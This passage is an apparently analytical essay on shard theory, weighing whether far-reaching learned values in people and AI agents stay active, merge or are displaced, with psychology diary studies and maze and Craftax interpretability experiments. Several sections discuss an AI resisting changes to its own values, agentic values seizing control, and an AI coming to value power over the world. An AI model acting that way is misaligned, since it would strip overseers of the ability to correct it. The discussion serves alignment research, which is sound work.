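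Lang had trouble seeing how the AI would stay motivated by diamonds while it learned things that have little to do with them. Suppose the AI gets 1,000 rewards in each of ten kinds of task, one of which is solving mazes. The diamond value has been active for all 10,000 rewards, and a maze-solving value for only the 1,000 earned in mazes. But both values were active for those 1,000, so the diamond value's other 9,000 rewards give it no obvious advantage in mazes.

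Lang describes two ways the AI might learn to solve a maze. The diamond value could come to include maze-solving, or a new value for solving mazes could form while the diamond value becomes less active in them. The second might happen if the diamond value had become so complicated that a separate value was simpler to build. If this happened often enough, the diamond value might eventually lose all its influence.

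Lang's rule for combining bids suggests when to expect this. (The following calculation is not his.) Suppose training can adjust each value's activation $a_i$ in a given situation, and the agent takes action $x$ and receives a reward. A standard learning rule then changes $a_i$ in proportion to

$$q_i(x) - \sum_y P(y \mid c)\, q_i(y)$$

This is how much the value favoured $x$, minus how much it favoured the agent's likely actions on average. For example, at a fork in the maze, the agent can see a diamond through a grating on the left, but the way to it is on the right. The maze value favours right by 3, and the diamond value, which is still crude, favours left by 2. With both fully active, the agent goes right 73% of the time. When it goes right and gets a reward, the change is about +0.8 for the maze value and −0.5 for the diamond value.

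A diamond value that could use the planner to find the route would favour right by 2. The agent would then go right more than 99% of the time, and both changes would be positive but tiny. So a specialised value weakens a general one where they disagree about what to do, and has little effect on it where they agree. Better planning should help a general value survive, because the value can then support steps that lead to its target indirectly as well as those that head straight towards it. The campaigner's concern about malaria can stay active while she does her accounts, since the project needs them. But if the concern makes her talk about mosquitoes at every dinner party, it may become less active there.

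Turner didn't share Lang's expectation that new values would take over in this way. He accepted that the diamond value could lose influence, but thought it was a question of degree. People who take up a new hobby don't usually lose their other values, and an AI that also cares about games can still make a lot of diamonds. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to get diamonds. It also allows specialised values to be active in some situations where the diamond value isn't, so a broad value needn't be active everywhere.

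### Predicting and avoiding triggers

An agent can also learn when its own values become active. Turner imagines wanting pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he plans to walk past the bag on his way out without realising that it will trigger the want, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating any. An AI that learns by predicting its future observations would have such mistakes corrected, so Turner expects it to get better at predicting its own triggers. This knowledge comes from learning to predict and isn't tied to any one value. If a concern for his health is active when he plans his route, he can use the knowledge to avoid the pretzels.

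In *Shard Theory*, Udell gives an example of someone avoiding a much larger change. They have an offer from a top law school, and the career it leads to would pay well enough to help with many of their goals. But they dislike their egotistical streak and expect that career to keep rewarding it, so they turn the offer down while their other values can still prevent the change. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin, even though they know it would be intensely rewarding.

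Chan includes a general version of this in his list of shard theory's main claims. The theory predicts that agentic shards, which pursue their targets strategically, will end up in control. For example, a concern for health keeps someone out of candy shops, so their liking for candy is never triggered there and stops being rewarded, while the concern for health continues to be rewarded. Training may speed this up by removing parts of a network that are of little use.

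Chan illustrates the effect with a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows one shard's advice at a time, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Suppose health and candy start with equal scores, and only the score for health rises:

| Rise in the score for health | Chance of following the candy shard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

The score for candy never falls in this model. If the person is in a sweet shop and their concern for health isn't active, their liking for candy will be as strong as ever. Udell suggests that this is how some people alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Their other values keep them away from alcohol, but once something triggers the wish to drink, that wish controls what they do. Avoiding triggers makes a rival value active less often but doesn't necessarily make it weaker when it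 is active, so the strategy works only as long as the agent can control what it encounters.

Some protection against new rivals requires no planning. *peligrietzer's shortform* gives the example of taking ketamine before studying maths. Someone tries it once and finds it very rewarding, but also learns that it has consequences that one of their strong existing values opposes. A single reward usually creates only a weak new value, so the strong one prevails the next time they consider taking it. This depends on reinforcement being gradual. Turner thinks that cocaine can be rewarding enough to create an unusually strong value with an unusually wide range of triggers, in which case the older values may not prevail the next time.

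An agent might also extend a value's triggers deliberately. Turner imagines a friend praising one of his essays. By default, the pleasure might strengthen his wish for the friend's approval, but he could instead focus on the careful thinking that went into the essay, hoping to strengthen his habit of thinking carefully. He has started doing this on a hunch and admits he has no tight argument that it works. He also suggests that an AI that cares about people could seek out situations where it is rewarded for helping them, which would make it care more. The campaigner could do both by thinking of the nets whenever a donor thanks her and spending more time with people who will praise her work on malaria.

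### How near values spread and manage their rivals

These methods are also available to values without distant targets. In another of Turner's examples, Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. She wants him to be happy and to like her. Converting would please him, but some of her other values would oppose converting for that reason. Instead she finds herself thinking that going to church with him would be respectful, that church is interesting, and that she can always leave. She goes, enjoys it, gradually comes to value religion, and converts.

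In Turner's explanation, Alice's values connected with Rick favour a plan to convert but hide its purpose from her other values. One reader objected that all her values are supposed to use the same world model, so the predicted conversion should be available to her atheism too. Turner's best guess was that some planning is unconscious and that not every value responds to all of it. Another reader proposed that Alice never planned to convert. In this version, she thinks of various fragments of plans, and only those that none of her strong values opposes survive, such as sitting close to Rick in church. A near value could then change her convictions gradually, as she keeps going to church, without foresight or deception.

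Wide target scope can give an agent a reason to protect a value. The campaigner's wish for a doughnut this morning gives her no reason to care what she wants next year, since she will have eaten it by then. But if she stops caring about malaria next year, fewer nets will arrive, so her present concern gives her a reason to prevent that change. Turner's AI similarly predicts that a change in its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects plans that would cause the change.

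This link between scope and breadth is real, but it doesn't require an ambitious aim. Someone who wants a quiet drink every evening for the rest of their life also has a reason to avoid friends who might talk them out of it. Ordinary rewards have the opposite effect. They mostly come soon, so they tend to broaden the triggers of near values, whether or not the agent plans anything. Better planning strengthens the deliberate methods, which is one reason to expect far-reaching values to gain control over behaviour as planning capacity grows, though we can't infer from this how much control they start with.

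### When the values merge

Turner's story ends with the AI's values merging. Before that, they sometimes interfere with each other. For example, the AI sees some diamonds nearby, goes to look at them, and misses a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. The AI would satisfy both parts of its diamond value, as well as its other values, better if it stopped making such mistakes.

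Turner imagines the AI modifying itself to remove these conflicts, which he calls a handshake between its values. The result is one utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by desirability) that is active in every situation. Udell similarly thinks that the better shards negotiate with one another, the more the agent's behaviour resembles maximising a blend of their aims.

If this is right, the objection that a value must be triggered holds only until the agent's values merge. After that, each value counts in every decision according to its weight in the utility function. The campaigner would take malaria into account in the coffee queue even if nothing there reminded her of it. So people who use shard theory to argue that near triggers will always limit far-reaching values are claiming more than Turner and Udell do.

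Triggers could still have a lasting effect, because in Turner's story only the values active at the time take part in the handshake. An inactive value might get no weight, unless the agent foresees that it will become active later and disrupt the arrangement. If the person who cares about future generations only while reading about them had to settle their values permanently, the result might be quite different in a library than in a kitchen.

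The merged rule might also apply to situations that none of the original values covered. Udell compares the process to moral philosophy, in which people look for one principle that agrees with their intuitions in every case where they have any. The rule has to give good results for each shard in the situations where that shard is active. This doesn't determine what the rule recommends anywhere else, so a set of near values could in principle produce a rule with very distant aims, or one with no distant aims.

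Turner has described convergence on a utility function as a fairly mild claim. An agent that cared about dogs and diamonds would want to stop daydreaming about dogs at work so that it could look after more dogs and get more diamonds. But it wouldn't spend much effort working out what to do in strange situations it never expected to meet. Its values might therefore merge thoroughly in ordinary life, while its behaviour elsewhere would still depend on whichever values happened to be triggered.

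Chan has reservations about the claim that agentic shards will seize power. He agrees that if shard theory is correct, an agent's shards should become more agentic on average as the agent becomes more coherent, but he is unsure how this would happen. The change might look like a power grab, or more like shards merging and reconciling. A near value, such as a liking for coffee, might have no influence after a power grab. After a merger it would keep some weight, and might still decide many small matters in which little else was at stake.

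### What an agent concludes when it reflects

Nate Soares, who argued that success at long tasks comes with something like wanting, doubts that Turner's training would produce an intelligent agent devoted to diamonds. He argues that an AI trained only on diamonds never particularly learns to think. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, the rewards for those tasks will also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also pick up goals that resemble the intended one, such as an attraction to glittering things or to stones cut in a certain style.

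His main concern is what happens when such an AI reflects on its values. He points out that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but that people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who reflects on this inconsistency could decide to care about people they can't see as much as about those in front of them, which would widen the triggers of their concern. They could also decide that they had been caring too much about the people in front of them, which would narrow those triggers.

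The value that feels strongest in the moment may not survive reflection. Soares gives the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it, and who might give up the mockery after reflecting. Turner accepts that this can happen but thinks it is understandable, because the mockery conflicts with other strong values that are active when the person reflects. An AI that chooses mainly by how many diamonds it expects would not adopt a utility function that led to fewer of them.

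Turner's reply depends on the diamond value being active during reflection, and readers disagreed about whether it would be. One reader treated reflection as a situation like any other, so the answer depends on how far training in mazes makes the diamond value active when the AI thinks about itself. Trainers could reward the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Another reader expected an interest in science or in gaining power to have the advantage, because these would be closely tied to the planning that first produces reflection. A value that was active in most practical situations could still be inactive during reflection.

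Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* describes related problems with a plan to give an AI shards that make it accept correction from people, and then make the AI much more intelligent. If those shards respond only to certain observations, they may never be triggered in unfamiliar situations that lack them. The shards could also lose their original goals if they do nothing to protect them, or lose influence if shards with other goals keep getting smarter while they don't. These problems threaten both near and far-reaching values, but the first is especially serious for a value about the distant future, because the agent has to keep pursuing it as the world becomes less like the one in which it learned.

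Kwa also doubts that people form their values only through competition and bargaining between shards. He thinks his own concern about animal suffering came partly from its high status in his culture and partly from noticing how similar animal suffering is to human suffering. He went vegan for a month, and decided afterwards that he had better moral intuitions when he no longer associated animals with food. Going vegan altered his triggers, as an agentic shard might lead someone to do. But he doesn't think that one shard defeating another explains his later judgement about which intuitions were better.

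### Ngo on how values become simpler and broader

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper that gave the InstructGPT example, thinks advocates of shard theory are so keen to reject the picture of a perfectly rational maximiser that they neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner denied neglecting it and pointed to the diamond story.

Ngo's own answer, in *Value systematization*, is that an agent can systematise its values by coming to treat them as special cases of a simpler value with a broader scope. For example, a childhood wish to win games can turn into a wish for large-scale achievements, and many separate worries about harm to nature can turn into environmentalism. Utilitarians take this especially far, starting with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ending up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Ngo worries that an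 AI that had learned to value curiosity, more tools and stockpiles of resources might similarly come to value power over the world.

This would connect breadth with scope more directly than the diamond story does. Winning games matters only when there is a game to play, but nearly any situation offers a chance of some larger achievement, which can be decades away. The new value is triggered by the situations that triggered the old ones and by others too, and its aims are more distant.

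Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far an agent systematises its values. Simplicity favours replacing many values with one, and conservatism favours keeping the values the agent has. People systematise their moral views much more than their tastes in food. AI systems may systematise less than people because they have more room to store complicated values. They may also do it suddenly when they encounter something new, just as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

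A broad value can also give way to a narrower one. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources in general, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if that is simpler, the broader value may disappear. Ngo calls this concretisation. He suggests that a person's general wish to do good can narrow to a few causes, and a general wish for friendship to a few friends. The campaigner's concern about malaria may have started as a concern about suffering everywhere.

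One reader asked why an agent should feel a need to resolve conflicts between its values, when people often just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. Ngo's best answer may be that unsystematic values often give no clear guidance, as when two moral rules conflict and there is no way to tell which should prevail. But a person can live with many such conflicts if they are rare or little depends on them.

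Another reader doubted that people who seem to have systematised their values have really done so. To this reader, many self-described hardcore utilitarians seemed more like people with a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind that fights the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If so, someone can sincerely adopt a single far-reaching value that applies to everything they do and still buy the coffee.

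## Whether people's distant goals hold against immediate desires

A person can sincerely hold a far-reaching value and still buy the coffee. How often this happens, and why, matters for the dispute. Pope and Turner developed shard theory mainly to explain human values, so human behaviour is a natural test of it. Psychologists have asked volunteers about their desires several times a day, and have run experiments on what helps people stick to a goal.

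### A week of desires

In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave handheld devices to 205 adults, mostly students, in and around Würzburg, Germany. For a week, the devices beeped seven times a day at unpredictable moments. Each time, participants reported any desire they had felt in the last half-hour and said how strong it was, whether it conflicted with one of their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

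They had a desire at half of the beeps they answered, and reported 7,827 in all. Almost half of these were for food, sleep or drink. A similar share (47%) conflicted at least mildly with a goal. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 17% of the ones they resisted and 70% of the ones they didn't, which for every 1,000 desires works out as follows:

| | Acted on | Not acted on |
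|---|---|---|
| **Resisted** | 73 | 347 |
| **Not resisted** | 404 | 176 |

When people tried to resist a desire, they usually succeeded. They acted on only about a quarter of the resisted desires they had rated "irresistible". This is evidence against the idea that people act on an immediate desire just because it is immediate. But people had not tried to resist most of the desires they acted on (404 out of 477).

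Some of the success in resisting desires may be due to people's surroundings. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) breaks the desires down by type. On average, the desire for sleep was stronger than the desire for food, and participants resisted it more often (61% of the time against 44%). Yet when they resisted, they gave in to it less often (15% against 22%). Surroundings could explain this, because in many places, such as a lecture, it is easier to eat than to lie down.

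These numbers also miss the cases that matter most to the objection that a value must be triggered, because participants could report a conflict only if they noticed it. In the coffee queue, the malaria campaigner would have reported a desire for coffee and no conflict, because she wasn't thinking about malaria. The desires reported without conflict therefore include harmless ones and ones that would have conflicted with a goal if the person had remembered it, and we can't tell them apart from the data.

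Some evidence suggests that noticing a conflict depends on more than the desire itself. The researchers asked 69 other people how problematic each type of desire would be for an average person. By these ratings, the desires of the women in the study were less problematic than the men's, but the women reported slightly more conflict. Perhaps the women had stricter goals, or their desires brought those goals to mind more readily.

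People also resisted fewer of their desires when somebody around them was doing what they wanted to do (28%) than when nobody was (38%). Among people who had drunk a lot, trying to resist lowered the chance of acting on a desire by only 11 percentage points, compared with around 50 normally. Both results fit shard theory's emphasis on context, though alcohol may weaken a goal's influence without making the person forget it.

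### People who seldom have to resist

Hofmann and colleagues found that people who scored highly on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and fewer conflicts, and tried to resist less often. They were no better at resisting than anyone else. The outside ratings also suggested that their desires were less problematic to begin with.

The researchers think such people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. This would be good evidence for the prediction that agentic shards gain influence by keeping their rivals from being triggered. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010), in *Can't control yourself*, say people control temptation by removing the tempting thing or turning their attention elsewhere. But the questionnaire result is only a correlation, and some people may score highly because they never much wanted the things that get others into trouble. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond resistance*,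 questions whether such people are unusually disciplined, and cites an experiment in which they ate more unhealthy snacks than others after a task that required self-control.

Getting started may be a more common difficulty than resisting temptation. In *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, participants sent in 41,461 reports and mentioned a self-control conflict in 34% of them. About half of these conflicts were over starting something, most often studying. About a fifth were over resisting a temptation, and the rest were over keeping going.

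Someone struggling to start studying is aware of the goal, so the value behind it is active, and the objection about triggers doesn't explain the struggle. The value may be too weakly active, or its bid may be weak even when it is fully active. Shard theory doesn't yet determine which.

### How much of the day runs on habit

People also do many things without feeling any desire they would think to report. In two diary studies, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), *Habits in Everyday Life*, used a watch alarm to prompt participants every hour to record what they were doing, thinking and feeling. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the person did it almost every day in stable surroundings. During habits, people were often thinking about something else. They more often had to think about what they were doing when the behaviour was unfamiliar or the surroundings varied.

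How much behaviour is habitual depends on the definition. In *Habits a repeat performance*, Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006) report that people in student and community samples repeated about 45% of their everyday behaviours in the same place almost daily. Mazar (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, gives a figure of 43% when the definition also takes into account whether people were thinking about something else.

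This is probably the best human evidence that familiar surroundings settle many decisions without values competing. Wood and colleagues add that past behaviour is most predictive when people have repeated it in a stable setting, while intentions are most predictive when the behaviour or the setting is new. If that is right, a distant goal should have the most influence when someone's routine is disrupted, such as after a move to another city.

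But a habit can also serve a distant value, as the campaigner's weekly review of her project does. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing six times a day for a week. They distinguished starting something out of habit, as when someone gets into the car without deciding to, from carrying it out by habit, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Participants started 65% of their behaviours out of habit and carried out 88% by habit, but 76% of the behaviours matched their intentions.

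Since 65% of the behaviours were started out of habit and 76% were intended, at least 41% were both, and at most 24% were habits that departed from the person's intentions. Familiar cues start most of what people do, and most of it is what they meant to do anyway. This doesn't show that distant goals are in control, because an intention can be as immediate as making coffee.

People may not know which of their actions are habits. Mazar's paper reports a study of helping among 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. The strength of participants' habits predicted their behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants gave more weight to inner states when explaining it. The campaigner might say that she buys coffee because she is tired, even if she would have bought it out of habit anyway. This is a problem for all the diary evidence,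 including the reports from Würzburg, because some of the desires people record may be explanations they supply afterwards.

### Turning an intention into a cue

People often fail to act on the distant goals they set. According to *Implementation Intentions*, a research overview, people act on their good intentions only 53% of the time. Across 422 studies with 82,107 participants, intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour, which Prestwich (2015, *Implementation intentions*) calls a large effect. But this link may partly reflect habit, since people who intend to exercise may already do so regularly. In 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, the resulting change accounted for only about 3% of the variation in behaviour.

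An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", like the campaigner's plan to ring the district office when it opens on Monday. The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 independent tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The tests involved more than 8,000 people and covered areas such as health and the environment. The comparison group had a goal but no such plan, so the result is the effect of adding the plan.

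The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people with only a goal. The news site Silicon Canals reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. At the lower end, the average person with a plan would do better than about 61% of people with only a goal.

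Gollwitzer and Sheeran also found strong support for the view that the plans work by bringing the chosen situation to mind more readily and making the response more automatic. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), in *Planning Goal Striving*, describe this as delegating control over the start of an action to a cue.

This result fits both the objection and the reply to it. People with a plan persist much better than people with only a goal, as the reply predicts. But they do so because a nearby situation now triggers the right behaviour, which is consistent with the objection.

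The result gives less support to the claim that better planning favours distant aims. An if-then plan is one step long and helps by linking a cue to an action. Looking further ahead might help someone choose a better cue, but it would add nothing else. The same technique would also serve a value with an immediate aim, such as when someone decides to buy a doughnut if the bakery is open.

### What commitment does to attention

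If-then plans help people start pursuing a goal. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied what happens to rival goals once someone is pursuing one. Thirty people played a game in which they filled nets with seafood and earned 25p for each full net. On every turn the game offered them some amount of fish, crab and octopus, and they chose one. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to empty it and start again.

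Suppose a net holds 40 animals and already has 20 crabs in it. If the offer of crab has fallen to 2 a turn and octopus has risen to 10, a player needs ten more turns to finish with crab but only four to start again with octopus. Unless the offers are about to change, the player should switch. The researchers compared people's choices with those of a computer model that simulated many possible future offers and chose whatever would fill the net fastest. By this standard, people stuck with their current catch too long, and more so the fuller the net was.

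The researchers separated two reasons to switch: temptation, a better offer of something else, and frustration, a fall in the offer of whatever the player was already collecting. As a net filled up, both had less effect on people's choices, but the effect of temptation faded faster, so people increasingly ignored the alternatives while staying fairly alert to signs that their own goal was failing.

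Attention seems to be part of the explanation. In a separate session, the three creatures flashed on screen for half a second before each choice, and players had to click where each had been. They remembered the position of the creature they were collecting better than those of the other two, and more so the longer they had been collecting it, although they knew the positions couldn't affect the offers. Players who showed this bias more strongly were also more reluctant to switch.

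This is the best experimental evidence that pursuing a goal can stop rival goals from competing with it. In shard theory's terms, the goal changes the inputs to the computations behind other values, so those values are less likely to become active. This effect is like the filter in Bratman's planning theory, except that it tightens gradually.

But the game didn't offer a choice between a distant goal and an immediate desire. A net took about seven turns to fill, and the tempting alternative was another net, which also gave no reward until it was full. The experiment shows that commitment protects whatever goal a person has chosen, near or far. In the same way, commitment to finishing a television series might keep thoughts of malaria from distracting someone who is halfway through it.

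The researchers also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain, followed players' progress towards a full net even between choices. Players whose activity followed their progress more closely tended to persist more. In a second study, 23 people with brain damage played the game. The five with damage to part of this area persisted less and filled their nets faster than the other patients. That suggests the area helps cause the persistence, but five people is a very small sample.

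### Why people hold on to goals

Sticking with a goal for longer than seems wise may be a sensible policy outside the laboratory. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), give three reasons: it saves the effort of constantly reconsidering, protects a decision from passing temptations, and gives people something to aim at when the real reward is too distant or abstract to guide what they do next.

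The third reason matters most for far-reaching values. The review borrows an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick of people who take up a sport for exercise or company but, once the game starts, mostly want to win. The campaigner wants fewer children to die, but she will hardly ever see that happen. The target "60,000 nets by March" gives her a count she can watch rise. If progress towards the target is itself rewarding, she gets rewards long before the outcome she cares about, and credit assignment can use those earlier rewards.

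This weakens the argument that far-reaching values need unrelated rewards, such as a friend's approval, to trigger them. It also means that much of what keeps her going is a near value, the wish to reach the next target. The review acknowledges that people can keep pursuing such a target after it stops serving its purpose.

People can become committed to a goal before they have invested anything in it. In one study the review describes, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stay with their choice once they knew the costs, although they had not yet put any effort into it. In another study, people making a series of linked decisions tended to select a goal by habit and then plan flexibly how to reach it.

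If people generally work like this, better planning will often help them achieve goals that habit has selected. Planning would then help people act on whichever values past rewards have made prominent, and it would help them act on a far-reaching value only if that value was among them. This is a real difficulty for the argument from planning capacity, but the evidence for it comes from one kind of laboratory task, and people plainly deliberate about some goals, such as whether to have children.

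### Influences from the top down

Shard theory's story about the baby and the juice builds up from a cue and a reward. The 2024 review that compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience objects that this describes only one kind of learning, conditioning. People can also direct their attention deliberately, connect unrelated experiences, and learn from what others tell them.

The review's case rests partly on research into attention. One brain network directs attention to whatever stands out, including things a person has learned to notice through past rewards. For example, people who had earned money for finding circles of a certain colour became quicker to spot that colour. Another network directs attention according to the person's goals, as when a student decides to concentrate on a lecture. The two networks interact, so the smell of smoke can still interrupt the student.

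The review also suggests most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from watching and listening to others. The campaigner may never have met a child with malaria before she joined the cause. If her concern came from a book or a teacher, its triggers need not resemble situations in which she was rewarded for helping. That would remove one of the objection's main reasons for expecting far-reaching values to have few triggers.

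A defender of shard theory can answer that top-down control is one more way to activate a value, but that does little to support the claim that past rewards determine when a value will be active. Still, the review doesn't treat deliberate control as reliable, since diets would be unnecessary if a conscious plan to be healthy always beat the desire for sweets.

Top-down influence may also extend to learning. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* reviews research on the connections between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum, which helps the brain learn from reward. Some of these connections run from the area that Holton and colleagues studied. According to one hypothesis, they carry an evaluation of outcomes that affects what the striatum learns and helps to update the person's goals. If so, a low quote from a net supplier could strengthen the campaigner's behaviour because it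 serves her goal, while someone without that goal would learn nothing from it. Nobody has yet established that the connections work this way.

### From volunteers to artificial agents

None of these studies tested whether far-reaching values gain more control over behaviour as people get better at planning, and a high self-control score doesn't measure how far ahead someone can think. To test this, researchers would have to compare good and poor planners who held the same distant goal, or teach planning to half of a group and follow everyone for years.

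The studies are also short. The participants in Würzburg kept records for a week, and the case of the net full of crabs covers only minutes. *No evidence for a reciprocal relationship* is a rare exception. Its researchers recorded the daily desires of 331 people and repeated this three and six years later. If giving in to a desire strengthens it, as the simplest version of shard theory implies, one might expect frequent lapses to lead to more addictive behaviour over time. The researchers found no evidence that lapses led to addictive behaviour, or the reverse. But only 170 people took part in the daily recording after six years, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

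Brain measurements can't yet make up for the weaknesses of self-report. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* found that measures based on these potentials, which are small electrical responses recorded from the scalp, did not predict how people pursued goals in daily life. Laboratory results, like the link between brain activity and persistence in the fishing game, may therefore be little help in predicting whether someone finishes a two-year project.

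Hunger comes back several times a day whatever a person has decided. An AI agent has no such needs unless training gives it something similar, so near values may interrupt it less often than they interrupt people. But it may also lack whatever narrows a person's attention to the goal they have chosen, in which case each interruption could disrupt its pursuit of a goal more.

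## Whether trained AI agents hold to distant goals

Researchers can run an AI agent thousands of times, change one input at a time and edit its internal workings, which they can't do with a person. Some have done this with small networks that learned a goal from reward, usually in a maze or a game. Others have given language models a goal in their instructions and watched how long the models kept to it. Only the experiments on small networks directly test learned values in shard theory's sense, and none of those networks learned a distant goal.

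### Cheese in the top-right corner

The first such test of shard theory's ideas used a network that solves mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) described it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which reported on a project that Turner proposed and supervised. Another team had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze during training. Mini and colleagues studied what the network did when the cheese was elsewhere.

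Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. To find out what made the difference, the researchers ran it in 5,239 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split at some point. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They then tried to predict its choice from three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
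- the number of steps from the split to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese.

The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. Predictions based on all three distances were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be wrong in 28.6% of mazes, so using the distances avoided more than a third of those errors.

The third distance is especially relevant to shard theory. If the network's only goal were to get cheese quickly, its choice would depend on the number of steps in the route, not on how close the cheese was on the other side of a wall. But closeness in the picture helped to predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for route length. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it, much as seeing a pouch of juice activates a child's juice-shard.

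Turner counts this as support. He says he had suspected, but not confirmed, that real systems develop several values that depend on the situation, and that he later found evidence for it in this network. The team also had the impression that both goals were more active in mazes that resembled the training mazes, as shard theory would predict. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three, and without it the predictions were right only 75.9% of the time.

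The evidence for visual closeness is weaker. Leaving it out reduced the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. The researchers also checked 13 networks, including the main one, trained with the cheese in corner blocks of different sizes. Visual closeness had the expected effect in nine of them, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13. Their effects don't require values that switch on and off, because a network with a constant liking for both the cheese and the corner would also choose differently depending on how far away each was.

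### Editing a goal from the inside

The researchers found more direct evidence inside the network. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those the network produced for a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the split in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

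They also measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's internal activity, and subtracted that change. In most of the mazes they examined, the network then behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The cheese was still in place and the network's weights were the same, so this is what one would expect if an inactive value has no influence on behaviour. A separate edit made the corner more attractive, and the two edits worked when combined, so the two goals seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

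It is less clear that each goal is a distinct part of the network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended this work to an agent with several targets. It found that the agent chose between them through patterns of activity that marked regions of interest and changed as it collected things, and that it had not developed a specialised channel for each target. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, another follow-up, describes the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question.

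One reader of the original work objected that the network's second goal was an artefact of its training, and that the network would nearly always have gone to the cheese if it had been trained with cheese all over the maze. This is probably right, but it fits shard theory's account of how values form. Another reader expected that treating agents as pursuing consequences would predict their behaviour better than shard theory at or even below human-level capability. Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He thought even GPT-4 was better described as having shards.

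The maze study can't settle that disagreement because neither goal is far-reaching. The network would reach either the cheese or the corner within one short run. The study is evidence that a learned goal can depend on triggers, but it didn't test what happens when one goal is much more distant than another.

### Long tasks without a visible long-range goal

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a post from June 2025, examined an agent whose tasks needed more steps. The agent was a network with about five million weights that played Craftax, a simple game similar to Minecraft. It earned rewards for achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, it needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and it needs a crafting table, which takes wood, to make a pickaxe.

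If the agent represents a goal, its internal activity might reveal what it will do next. The researcher trained simple models, known as linear probes, to predict from that activity which item the agent would gather or make next. These probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observations. The next step is often clear from the screen, so the agent may not need to represent a goal. Using the probes to push the agent towards a different goal failed.

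A second method worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent, each with a single reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

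The post compares this to strengthening shards. It suggests that the weights produce an immediate response under certain conditions, and finds no sign that the agent reasons about distant goals. If so, training on tasks with many steps produced an agent that can do them without any far-reaching value, which counts against the idea that such tasks require one.

The author calls the research preliminary, though, and linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush and colleagues, whom the post also cites, found long-range planning in another network that was trained with reward and had no built-in planner, so reward can produce either kind of agent.

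### Values that survive further training

Shard theory also holds that an agent's past rewards explain which values it has now. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a version of this with 108 agents. Each learned to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most then had a second stage of training with another object or, in some cases, the same one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running it 100 times on each of 276 pairs.

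Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they largely did. The researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

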